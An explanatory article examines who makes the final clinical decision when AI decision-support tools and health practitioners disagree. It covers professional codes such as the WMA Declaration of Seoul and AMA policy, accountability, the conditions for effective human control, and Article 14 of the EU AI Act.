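# Who makes the final clinical decision when AI tools and practitioners disagree

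## How AI advice enters clinical decisions

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or advice about a particular patient. It includes pop-up warnings that two drugs interact, which have existed for decades, and chatbots that suggest a diagnosis, which are only a few years old. Insurers and governments use related software to decide what care they will pay for. The advice or decisions from any of these tools can conflict with the judgment of the practitioner, the licensed professional (such as a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or therapist) responsible for the patient's care. The final decision is the one that takes effect unless someone with authority over it changes it, though the patient can still refuse the care.

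### Types of tool

The simplest output is an alert, a message that appears in the electronic record when data in the record meet a condition. For example, if a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a warning appears before the prescription goes through.

AI image readers mark what looks abnormal in a scan or photograph, or move the scan up the radiologist's queue. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,039 AI tools for imaging, nearly 80% of all the AI devices it had authorised, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

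A risk score is a number or category for the chance of an event such as hospital readmission, death in intensive care, or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). AI advice can also be a ranking. The Royal College of GPs' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* describes how some British GP surgeries use AI to analyse patients' online requests and help put them in order of urgency. Such a ranking can take effect before any practitioner has looked at the request, so a disagreement may exist without anyone noticing it.

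Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to write replies. The practitioner types a question and gets back a few paragraphs, which may include possible diagnoses, a drug and dose, or a whole plan. OpenEvidence, an American service for clinicians, is the best documented example.

Some algorithms classify patients for funding. They use the answers from an assessment to assign each patient a class or level, which determines how much care the insurer or government body will pay for. This output is hardly advice, since it can take effect without going through a practitioner.

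One model's output can take several of these forms. *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a slide deck from ONC, the US federal office that certifies health records software, lists alerts, order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and drugs) and flowsheets (running charts of a patient's measurements) among the places where a model's output can appear. The form determines what happens when the practitioner does nothing. An unopened risk score has no effect, while a funding level applies whether or not anyone agrees with it.

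### Fixed rules and learned models

A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders a drug the patient is allergic to. A learned system gets its conditions from data. Developers give it many past cases with known outcomes, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes reasonably well.

US rules for health records software make a similar distinction. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a tool is "predictive" if its algorithms or models "derive relationships from training data" and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Tools that rely on pre-defined rules from expert consensus are called "evidence-based". Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* gives as examples the SOFA index, which scores how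 badly a patient's organs are failing, and the New York Heart Association's classes of heart failure. The developer decides which category a product belongs to, and ONC does not check.

In ONC's slides, "learned" tools range from simple, ordinary risk calculators, such as the ASCVD model for heart attacks and strokes and APACHE IV for deaths in intensive care, to neural networks and ChatGPT. A doctor could in principle work through a simple risk equation by hand, but no one could do this for a language model.

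A practitioner who disagrees with a fixed rule can read it, see which input triggered it, and judge whether its writers had a patient like hers in mind. A complex learned model may give her a score or a highlighted patch of a scan with little explanation. But a fixed rule applies to unusual patients exactly as written, even when it fits them badly. Either kind of system can produce an automated decision, one in which no person chooses the result. A funding formula with no machine learning can therefore be more binding on a patient than an advanced chatbot's output.

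### From finding to payment

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner falls at home and hits her head. The emergency department sends her for a CT scan.

The first decision is whether the scan shows blood inside the skull. A radiologist normally makes it by reading the images and signing a report. An AI image reader may also have checked the scan within minutes and flagged it.

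The emergency physician then makes a diagnosis from the report, the fall, the blood thinner, the examination and the blood tests. The record may already contain a risk score. The physician may also describe the case to a chatbot and ask what else could explain it.

The next decision is which treatment to recommend. If the patient has a bleed, the physician, probably after calling a neurosurgeon, might advise stopping the blood thinner, reversing its effect and watching her in hospital. AI advice also enters at this stage, through chatbots and treatment suggestions built into the record.

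The patient decides whether to consent, or someone with legal authority decides for her if she is too confused to do so. AI enters this step through both physicians and patients. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of US physicians said they use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and 30% thought that most of their own patients were probably using AI. A patient may well arrive with a second opinion from a chatbot.

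A practitioner with the authority to prescribe puts the plan into action by entering an order, a pharmacist checks it, and a nurse gives the drug. Alerts and order sets have long been part of this process, but software is starting to take on a larger role. As of early 2026, Utah had just begun a pilot of AI-supported prescribing, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), which raises the question of how such recommendations fit with clinicians' judgement and liability.

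The last step is payment, where the funder makes a coverage decision about whether and how much it will pay for the patient's care. In an emergency, the bill usually follows the treatment. Much planned care, however, requires prior authorisation, which means the funder must approve payment before the care is given. Software can help the practice write the request and help the funder assess it.

A clinical decision involves at least three kinds of authority. Practitioners make the finding, the diagnosis, the recommendation and the order, the patient gives or refuses consent, and the funder decides whether to pay. A rule that "the doctor decides" covers only the practitioners' part, and a funder's refusal to pay can in practice block what the doctor decided.

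### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

How much weight should a flag on the woman's scan carry? Three numbers bear on that:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged.
- The base rate is how common the condition is among the people tested.

Suppose a hospital runs an AI image reader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 1,000 head scans, of which 20 show a bleed (a base rate of 2%). These figures are made up for the arithmetic.

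| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The software catches 18 of the 20 bleeds, but it also flags 5% of the 980 clear scans, which is 49 people. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct. Most flags are false alarms, even though the software classifies most scans correctly, because clear scans are so much more common than bleeds.

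If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a unit that sees only severe head injuries, where 200 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, it would flag 180 of those and 40 of the 800 clear ones. About 82% of its flags would be right. A claim that a tool is "90% accurate" is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe it in a given case, unless one knows which of these quantities the figure refers to and who the patients were.

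Radiologists, like AI software, have a sensitivity and a specificity. We need evidence, not just calculations, to determine how the two compare and what to conclude when their readings conflict.

### Two disagreements

In the first case, the software flags a small bleed on the woman's scan, but the radiologist reads the scan as clear. If clinicians ignore a correct flag, she goes home on a blood thinner with blood collecting in her skull. Acting on a false one means she stops taking a drug that protects her from clots and perhaps spends an unnecessary night in hospital. Whether she has a bleed is a factual question, and a second radiologist or a repeat scan may settle it within hours. The radiologist can also override the software, which means setting its output aside and deciding otherwise.

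The second case concerns an 82-year-old man who lives alone and has trouble washing, cooking and climbing the stairs. A trained assessor visits him, asks a standard set of questions and enters his answers. An algorithm uses them to set a funding level, which covers less help than the assessor thinks he needs. She may have noticed something the form has no place for, such as a daughter who is about to move away. A scan can't settle the disagreement, because "enough" home care depends partly on what a society is willing to pay for. The assessor may also be unable to change the result. Australia's aged care system uses an algorithm of this kind, and its assessors cannot override it.

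In the scan case the software advises and a practitioner decides, but in the home care case the software's output is the decision unless somebody has the authority to change it. People call both "AI in healthcare", and much confusion comes from applying reassurances about the first to the second.

### How many practitioners use these tools

The American Medical Association's survey of 1,692 US physicians, conducted in January and February 2026, is probably the best general source. In it, 72% of physicians had brought at least one use of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.

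Much of this use is some distance from a clinical decision.

| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Only about one physician in six reported using AI to help with diagnosis. But looking something up is hard to separate from taking advice. A doctor who asks AI to summarize the standard treatment for a condition while a patient waits is very likely to act on the answer.

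Use has probably grown since then. By November 2026, more than half of US physicians in a survey by Doximity, a company that runs an online network for physicians, said they used AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a company survey.

Usage records avoid the problem of self-report. In October 2026, *JAMA* published a study of about 950,000 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had used the AI tool OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinical decisions, particularly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis accounted for 13.9%.

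Practitioners also ask AI tools about fields they know less well. In every specialty, at least 35% of the questions were about another field of medicine, and the share was highest in emergency medicine, at 88%, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the study. These are the questions on which practitioners are least equipped to spot a wrong answer. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study measured only use, not whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

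British figures are lower for family doctors. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 28% of 2,108 GPs surveyed used AI tools in clinical practice, and more than half of those users had found at least some of their tools themselves. Among GPs who use AI, 57% use it for notes and 28% for help with difficult decisions about a patient, according to Eastern Eye's *Three in ten GPs use AI*. Those who use it for difficult decisions are roughly 8% of all GPs surveyed. Royal College of Physicians' *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI* reports that 69% of 305 UK physicians surveyed put clinical questions to AI tools through personal access. In such cases the hospital may have no record that AI advice played any part.

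Practitioners get risk scores through their employers, so adoption is better measured by hospital. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their records systems, up from 66% a year earlier, according to the federal health technology office, ASTP (2025). Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) reports that 92% of the hospitals using it did so to predict how inpatients would fare. Most hospitals had checked some of their models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had checked most or all of them.

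The number of regulated AI devices also keeps growing. The FDA had authorised about 1,600 by September 2026, mostly through a streamlined route for products that resemble ones already on the market, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). This kind of authorisation is weak evidence that a device benefits patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) reviewed all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by early December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

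## Clinical independence in professional codes

Under most professional codes, the practitioner makes the final decision when software disagrees with her. That rule rests on clinical independence, a principle doctors developed as a defence against governments, employers and insurers. Its main source is the *WMA Declaration of Seoul on Professional Autonomy and Clinical Independence* (2008), issued by the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations. Delegates from 42 of these associations adopted the Declaration, according to the WMA's *Doctors’ Clinical Independence Essential to High Quality Medical Care, says WMA*.

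### The Declaration of Seoul

The World Medical Association treats professional autonomy and clinical independence as one idea, meaning that individual physicians are free to use their professional judgment in treating patients "without undue or inappropriate influence by outside parties or individuals". The 2008 version had only "undue influence", and the association added "inappropriate" when it amended the text in 2018.

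The WMA does not define either adjective, though a lot depends on them. It does explain that it objects to "unreasonable restraints" from governments and administrators because they may lack a basis in evidence and may damage patients' trust. By that test, an AI tool does not threaten a doctor's independence just by giving her unwelcome advice. An allergy warning or a flag on a head scan is information she can choose whether to use.

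A hospital that marked its doctors down each time they disagreed with the software could create a conflict of interest for them. In its policy on conflicts of interest (2009, revised October 2025), the World Medical Association lists mandatory institutional requirements and career pressures as possible sources of conflict.

The Declaration covers only physicians. Other members of the care team should not interfere with the independence of the physician with ultimate responsibility, but they should have a way to raise concerns without fear of reprisal. The same argument applies to nurses, pharmacists and other practitioners when they make their own decisions, as their codes recognise.

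### What clinical independence leaves out

Clinical independence does not entitle doctors to ignore evidence. In the Declaration, the World Medical Association limits autonomy by "professional rules, standards and the evidence base", and it accepts that ethics committees and peer review may restrict what a doctor does. A radiologist who dismisses a well-tested image reader because he dislikes computers therefore cannot rely on the Declaration, and if good evidence supports the tool, the evidence-base limit counts against his decision.

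Clinical independence does not cover the profession's income or market position, though associations often defend these together with clinical judgment. In June 2026, American Medical Association delegates voted to support a federal law to stop insurers, private equity firms and other non-physicians from directing doctors' clinical decisions. According to the association's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), the same clause would protect physicians' "operational authority" over their practices, and the association also wants only physicians or physician-owned groups to own those practices. Ownership is at best a rough guide to whether a doctor's judgment is free, since an investor-owned clinic could leave every clinical decision to its doctors and a doctor-owned one could press its staff to order profitable scans.

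Patients have their own autonomy, which lets them decide which treatments to accept but not what a physician recommends. Under the World Medical Association's *Lisbon declaration* on patients' rights, doctors have a duty to act on conscience and in the patient's interest, and to make an "equal effort" to guarantee patient autonomy. The woman with the head injury can refuse to stop her blood thinner, whatever her physician and the software recommend. But she can't oblige the physician to order a treatment he considers inappropriate, including one a chatbot suggested to her.

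### The argument for it

In the Declaration the WMA mostly asserts the value of independence. A fuller argument would have these premises:

1. A patient needs an adviser whose loyalty is undivided.
2. The practitioner treating the patient knows relevant facts that no dataset holds.
3. Someone must answer for the decision, and a person can fairly answer only for a decision she was free to make.

If all of this is true, outsiders should not overrule the practitioner's judgment of what the patient needs. Each premise has a serious objection.

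#### Undivided loyalty

An insurer must consider all its members and its own budget, and a software vendor has products to sell. In the Declaration of Seoul, the World Medical Association warns that economic studies done from a funder's perspective may emphasise savings over health. The Association's *Declaration on Physician Independence and Professional Freedom*, a forerunner of the Seoul text, had already addressed conflicts of interest over cost containment and the physician's duty to advocate for the individual patient.

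One objection to giving doctors the final decision is that they have interests too. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has a financial reason to operate. National medical associations negotiate on doctors' behalf, "sometimes as a trade union", according to the *WMA Resolution on the Independence of National Medical Associations* (2011). When these associations say that doctors should make the final decision, they are also protecting their members' work from a possible competitor. Pulse reports that British GPs' local representatives voted for a motion that only a doctor with full training and suitable experience can effectively challenge an AI. That may be true, but GPs would also benefit if people believed it.

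One reply is that a self-interested claim can still be correct. Doctors' conflicts of interest are also easier to manage than most, because a patient can get a second opinion and a regulator can discipline a doctor who exploits patients. Patients have much less chance of discovering what a vendor built its model to favour. This is a reasonable argument for letting a practitioner decide, but a poor one for requiring a physician, since a nurse or pharmacist can owe a patient the same loyalty. Yet the American Medical Association records that the delegates who met in June 2026 also renewed their opposition to independent practice by advanced practice nurses in the US veterans' health system. Defending that position would take evidence about competence, because the loyalty argument doesn't support it.

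#### Facts outside the data

The home care assessor knew that the daughter planned to move, but the algorithm didn't have that information. A family doctor may know that a patient halves his tablets to save money. Facts like these can change the right decision, and software can't take account of them if nobody has entered them.

But private knowledge explains only some of what practitioners do. Two doctors with the same facts about a patient may recommend different treatments because they trained in different places or picked up different habits. A rule that protects every doctor's judgment also protects this unjustified variation. Software may also draw on patterns from far more patients than any one doctor will see.

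Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an opinion piece that former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors published in *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied that "simply performing a diagnostic test" is not the practice of medicine. His reply is in some tension with his association's own policy, which defines diagnosing disease and interpreting diagnostic tests as the practice of medicine and reserves them for licensed physicians and people they supervise. In 2026 the association's board recommended keeping that policy, according to the American Medical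 Association's *Reference Committee B*. Whyte referred to performing a test, not interpreting one, but he was responding to an argument about diagnosis.

The Declaration's own limits provide a better reply to the objection. Independence protects a practitioner's departure from standard advice when she has a reason for it, so a colleague can ask her what the software missed. If she cites the daughter's move, the colleague can check it and judge whether it matters. If she can't name anything, her disagreement deserves less weight, although experienced clinicians sometimes notice that a patient is ill before they can say why.

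How much information the practitioner has that the software lacks depends on the task. In home care, it may be a great deal. With a head scan, the radiologist reads the same image that the software analyzes, and the radiologist's advantage is mostly the patient's history. That advantage shrinks as developers give their models more of the patient's record. The premise that the practitioner has extra information therefore depends on the tool and can stop being true as tools change.

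#### Someone who answers

A doctor can explain her decision to a grieving family, and a regulator can take away her licence, but neither is possible with software. It seems unfair to hold her responsible for a decision that someone else makes.

A doctor who orders an expensive treatment is not usually accountable for the patients who go without because the money has been spent. Health ministers and insurers are, at least in principle, accountable for this to voters and members. The need for accountability therefore seems to give funders a say in clinical decisions as well.

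In the Declaration, the World Medical Association calls priority setting and limits on coverage "essential" and expects physicians to consider available resources. But it objects that funders often set these limits out of public view, using rules that may reflect neither the evidence nor patients' interests.

Separating the two decisions largely answers the objection. The practitioner is responsible for her judgment of what the patient needs, while the funder publicly takes responsibility for what it refuses to buy. On this view, budget limits are compatible with clinical independence. A funder would violate that independence if it changed the assessment of need to fit its budget, because the practitioner would then appear to have made a judgment she never made.

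Together, the premises give practitioners a strong claim to form and state their own judgment, but a weaker claim to have it carried out, since that varies with the task and depends on other people's money.

### The World Medical Association's AI statement

The World Medical Association (WMA) applied the principle of clinical independence to AI in October 2025, when its general assembly in Porto adopted the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*. The WMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI designed to support human capabilities without replacing them.

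#### Physician-in-the-loop

Its central rule, physician-in-the-loop, is that a licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs before they affect clinical care and keep final authority over them. In a team, the other relevant professionals should be "adequately consulted", but the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

Few hospitals could apply this rule literally to every alert and score they now use. If software sorts patients' requests by urgency, a physician would have to look at the requests it put last before their place in the queue delayed anyone's care. A nurse who responded to a sepsis score on her own authority would break the rule, even if hospital protocol required her to respond at once.

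In its preamble, however, the World Medical Association recognises that AI may perform independently in "specific, well-defined tasks", though "always under human accountability". It doesn't explain how this is compatible with requiring a physician to review all outputs. Perhaps the independent tasks are ones that never shape clinical care, such as sending appointment reminders, in which case the exception would be harmless but of little clinical importance. Or perhaps a person can be accountable for outputs that nobody reviewed one by one. That would be a large exception to the central rule, because a hospital could then let software clear normal chest X-rays by itself, provided that a named person answered for its error rate.

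Wording elsewhere in the statement slightly supports the larger exception. The WMA wants the required level of explanation to rise with clinical risk and with "the degree of autonomy granted to the system", which would make little sense if no clinical system had any autonomy. But the WMA's press release about the statement, *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration*, leaves the exception out. In it, WMA council chair Jack Resneck Jr. says physicians "must stay in control of clinical decisions". If a hospital wanted to automate a task and a doctor objected, the hospital could quote the preamble and the doctor the definition.

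#### Payment and insurers

The WMA also opposes making the use of AI a condition of "licensure, participation, or reimbursement". This protects a doctor who doesn't trust a tool from losing payment for working without it. But if a tool clearly prevented deaths, a funder might have good reason to insist on it, as it might insist on any other proven test.

The clause has two other weaknesses. It appears among the recommendations for healthcare facilities, which generally don't set licensing or reimbursement rules. It also concerns AI that doctors use, so a funder could follow it while using its own AI to refuse to pay for what those doctors recommend.

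The World Medical Association (WMA) addresses insurers' use of AI in a section on patients' rights. It says patients should receive understandable explanations of how AI contributes to their care, and should be able to dispute AI recommendations they think are wrong and seek redress. These rights must also apply when insurers use AI to determine "patient care, payment, and coverage", wording in which the WMA acknowledges that insurers determine care as well as payment. But the passage only lets patients challenge a decision afterwards and does not require a physician to review an insurer's output before it takes effect. The WMA asks only for "appropriate human oversight" of administrative systems in general, a category in which an insurer might place its own software.

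### Final responsibility and shared accountability

The World Medical Association makes two claims about responsibility that are hard to reconcile. It says that final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician". It also says that responsibility should be shared among developers, healthcare organisations, regulators, researchers and clinicians in proportion to their roles, "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone".

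Suppose a hospital installs an image reader and sets its threshold wrongly, so that it misses small bleeds. Late one night, a radiologist who doesn't know this is reassured by the absence of a flag and reads a scan with a small bleed as clear. He answers for his reading, because he looked at the images and signed the report. The hospital answers for the threshold, and the vendor may have to answer for confusing instructions. Accountability is a duty to explain and answer for a decision, and several people made decisions here, so holding the radiologist accountable is consistent with holding others accountable too.

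Giving the physician the final decision conflicts with the WMA's rejection of defaulting responsibility to a single actor if "final" means that the physician takes whatever responsibility the others avoid. The hospital may blame the vendor and the vendor may blame the hospital's settings, which leaves the person who signed the report responsible. British doctors already worry about this. *AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) reports that research by MDDUS, which defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, found concern that badly implemented tools could leave clinicians responsible for errors in AI outputs.

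The claims also conflict when the physician couldn't change the result. She can't fairly be held responsible for a funding level she couldn't alter, or for an output that took effect before she saw it.

Both claims can therefore be true, but only if each person answers for their own decisions and the physician was really free to decide otherwise. The WMA comes close to stating the first condition but never states the second, although its own case for clinical independence requires it.

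The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, says in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Those who created, tested or updated the technology, "whether developers, employers or doctors", remain responsible for that work once the technology is in use. Nobody has "final" responsibility for the whole. How courts divide the cost of a mistake is a separate question of legal liability.

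### The American Medical Association's policies

In June 2026 the American Medical Association's House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, adopted several positions on AI. One resolution before the delegates was titled "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence". The committee in charge recommended replacing it and two related resolutions with other text, according to the association.

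The policy delegates adopted sets conditions for autonomous and semi-autonomous tools rather than banning them. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the tools must work within a physician-led team "at the direction of the treating physician", have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective, respect continuity of care, and follow the relevant regulations, including those on liability.

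The American policy's requirement that a tool act "at the direction of" a physician is looser than requiring a physician to review every output. A doctor could direct a tool to adjust a patient's insulin overnight without seeing each adjustment. But the policy is stricter than the WMA's exception for well-defined tasks in that it calls for the treating doctor to be in charge. The WMA asks only for "human accountability", which a hospital manager might satisfy.

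The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* opposes using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physician review in coverage decisions. According to Henry, when an insurer uses AI or another algorithm in refusing care, the association wants the doctor and the patient to receive the tool's clinical logic, evidence sources and version history. It also wants audits at least once a year and after any material change to the model, its training data or the guidelines.

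A physician's review before an insurer refuses coverage is more useful to a patient than a right to complain afterward. But the reviewing physician may work for the insurer and may never meet the patient. Such a physician brings medical knowledge to the coverage decision, but not the undivided loyalty to the patient that is part of the argument for clinical independence.

The American Medical Association's position has developed since June. In October it published a framework for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Its message, as Bruce (2026) summarises it in the Becker's Hospital Review article *AMA*, is that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence. In November the association announced a new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". These positions are compatible, but they differ from the view that clinical authority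 belongs to physicians by definition. It seems an AI system could earn some authority without ever getting a licence.

### Other professions and regulators

In May 2026 the World Medical Association (2026) addressed the World Health Assembly together with the international bodies for dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists. They asked for regulation to ensure that "licensed health professionals retain final clinical authority". This wording covers more professions than "physician-in-the-loop". A pharmacist could have final authority over a dose alert, and a physiotherapist over an exercise plan that software suggested. The broader wording also fits the argument for independence better, because that argument isn't specific to physicians.

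The joint statement is weaker evidence of agreement than the 47 million professionals it represents might suggest. The WMA had already delivered nearly the same text to the World Health Organization's Executive Board on behalf of the whole group. That version, the World Health Professions Alliance's *EB158 Individual Statement*, cited the WMA's own AI policy. The other professions endorsed a position the doctors' body had already taken, and may not have reached it independently.

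Regulators have mostly applied their existing codes to AI. Ahpra registers Australian health practitioners, working with a national board for each profession. Its *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* states that practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use and "must apply human judgment to any output of AI". This applies even when the medical devices regulator has approved the tool. The guidance says practitioners should at least read the product information on how developers trained and tested the tool, what it is for and where not to use it. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) sets out the same principles for nurses and midwives. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI clinical use guide* (2025) gives advice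 on meeting these duties before, during and after using a tool.

Hardly any of this covers what a practitioner should do when she disagrees with the software. The General Medical Council writes that it can't tell doctors what to do in individual situations. The Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) raises the question of how far professionals should rely on, question or ignore an AI recommendation, and finds limited guidance for health and social care staff in the UK.

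The Medical Council of New Zealand, which regulates the country's doctors, advises them in its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) to record their use of AI in the patient's notes whenever it influences a clinical decision. If a doctor doesn't follow an AI recommendation, and this has significant implications for the patient's care, she should also record her reasoning, so that someone can check it. This makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing. A doctor who accepts the recommendation only has to note that she used the tool, unless the use was unusual, although she should also check that the output is accurate and suits the patient.

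The Medical Council of New Zealand also tells doctors to use AI only where they are competent and can interpret its output for the individual patient. Many doctors probably don't follow this, since OpenEvidence users often ask about fields of medicine other than their own, although looking up an unfamiliar topic differs from practising outside one's competence.

### Whom the texts bind

The WMA cannot discipline doctors. Its texts take effect when a national body adopts them, which may happen more directly where the medical association is also the regulator. The American Medical Association says its policies are positions that commit it to lobby, and that they normally lapse after ten years unless delegates renew them.

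A regulator's guidance has more force because the regulator can judge a practitioner's conduct against it. In Britain, the General Pharmaceutical Council holds pharmacists personally accountable for their decisions when they use AI. It also expects pharmacy owners to meet its standards and to check that AI tools are safe and suitable, Pharmacy Business reports.

| Issued by | Text | Practitioners | Employers and funders |
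|---|---|---|---|
| World Medical Association | Declaration of Seoul; AI statement | Advice | Advice |
| American Medical Association | June 2026 policies | Advice | No force unless legislators act |
| World Medical Association, with other professions | Joint statement | No direct effect | No direct effect; a request to governments |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Clinical use guide | Advice that restates binding duties | No binding duties |
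| Ahpra | AI guidance | Explains binding codes | No binding duties |
| General Medical Council | AI guidance | Applies binding standards | States expectations of employers and developers but does not regulate them |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | AI guidance | Sets expected conduct | No binding duties |
| General Pharmaceutical Council, via Pharmacy Business | Position statement | Applies binding standards | Covers pharmacy owners, not funders |

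Regulators have seldom had to enforce these duties. The General Medical Council received eight AI-related complaints about doctors in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026). It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received its first four referrals in 2025 and one more in 2026 by the time of that report. These numbers are small given how many British GPs use AI. They may be low because little goes wrong, or because patients rarely learn that AI played a part.

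Doctors' professional codes govern only doctors, so a hospital or insurer that ignores a doctor's judgment does not breach them. Binding the organisation requires legislation, a contract or a licence condition, and some legislatures have begun to protect practitioners who override AI at work. The American Medical Association has also tried to work through its own profession. Its *AMA adds more to its game plan to fix prior authorization* reports that delegates take the position that physicians who review prior authorisation requests for insurers are making medical decisions. If state law treated these reviews as medical decisions, a medical board could hold the reviewers to the same standards as other doctors, but it would still have nobody to discipline when software refused a request without a physician's review.

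## What it takes for the practitioner's decision to be final

A radiologist has formal authority over a report because her signature makes it official. Professional codes mostly settle who has this authority. A practitioner has effective control if a different judgment on her part would have led to different care for the patient. A doctor who signs a stack of repeat prescriptions without reading them has formal authority but no effective control. A nurse who holds back a dose that looks wrong controls what the patient gets, at least for the next hour, regardless of who signed the order.

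### Conditions for effective control

Suppose the software is wrong about one patient. For the practitioner to put this right, she has to notice the error, and then her view has to make a difference. To notice it, she needs:

- information about the patient, preferably including some that the software lacks, and about where the tool tends to fail
- the competence to judge the question herself
- time to do so

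For her view to make a difference, she also needs:

- legal power to decide otherwise
- freedom from any penalty large enough to deter her
- an output that has not already triggered the action

If any of these conditions is missing altogether, the error reaches the patient unless someone else catches it. Even when all of them are met, the practitioner may miss the error, because people with enough time and knowledge still sometimes accept wrong outputs (automation bias).

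Senior doctors sign their juniors' orders unread, which may seem to fail this test too, but the junior doctor who wrote the order has usually seen the patient and thought about the dose. If software drafts the order and the senior doctor signs it unread, nobody has done so.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a doctor approves 300 AI outputs an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and 1% of them are wrong. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can check only 30 in that hour, and if she picks them at random, she will find on average 0.3 of the three errors. Her legal power over all 300 is of little use without time to check them. She would do better to check the 30 cases where a mistake would be worst, but the other 270 would then be automated decisions, and her name on them would be misleading. A high approval rate doesn't always mean the checks are inadequate, though, because 12 seconds may be enough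 to confirm that a reminder letter names the right clinic.

Suppose a nurse receives a sepsis alert that calls for treatment, and the hospital lets her depart from it only with a doctor's permission. She is at the bedside and thinks pain explains the patient's fast pulse, but the decision belongs to the doctor, who doesn't have her information. If he answers the phone at once and listens, they have effective control together. But at four in the morning, with one doctor covering several wards, she will probably follow the alert because she can do that without waiting.

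A practitioner's control is harder to judge when an AI system's proposal takes effect by default. Suppose a system proposes a new insulin dose that takes effect at 6 pm unless a doctor objects. If she doesn't object, she may have read the proposal and agreed, or she may have been in surgery all afternoon and made no decision. The hospital could restore her control by requiring her explicit approval, but a patient might then wait too long for a change he needs. Where delay is dangerous, the default might be better for patients even though no practitioner controls it.

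A low risk score can remove the practitioner from the decision. Suppose the hypothetical hospital with 1,000 head scans and 20 bleeds lets its image-reading software clear scans, so that radiologists read only the flagged ones. The software misses two bleeds, and no radiologist disagrees because none sees those scans. Whoever set the software's threshold made the important decision in advance for every patient. Checking a random tenth of the 933 cleared scans would find only about one missed bleed per 5,000 patients scanned.

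People can still control a system like this as a whole by choosing its threshold, auditing its errors and switching it off. That may be safer than having tired doctors approve every output. But people are then controlling the overall policy rather than deciding each case, so a hospital that relies on this kind of control shouldn't tell patients that a doctor decided their case.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

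Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

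These duties cover information, competence and much of the power to override the tool. They cover time only through the vague word "support", and neither Article expressly protects a practitioner whose employer dislikes her overrides. Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a dangerous use might well require prior approval, while a safer one could run by itself under supervision. Read literally, the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule would forbid even the safer use from running by itself.

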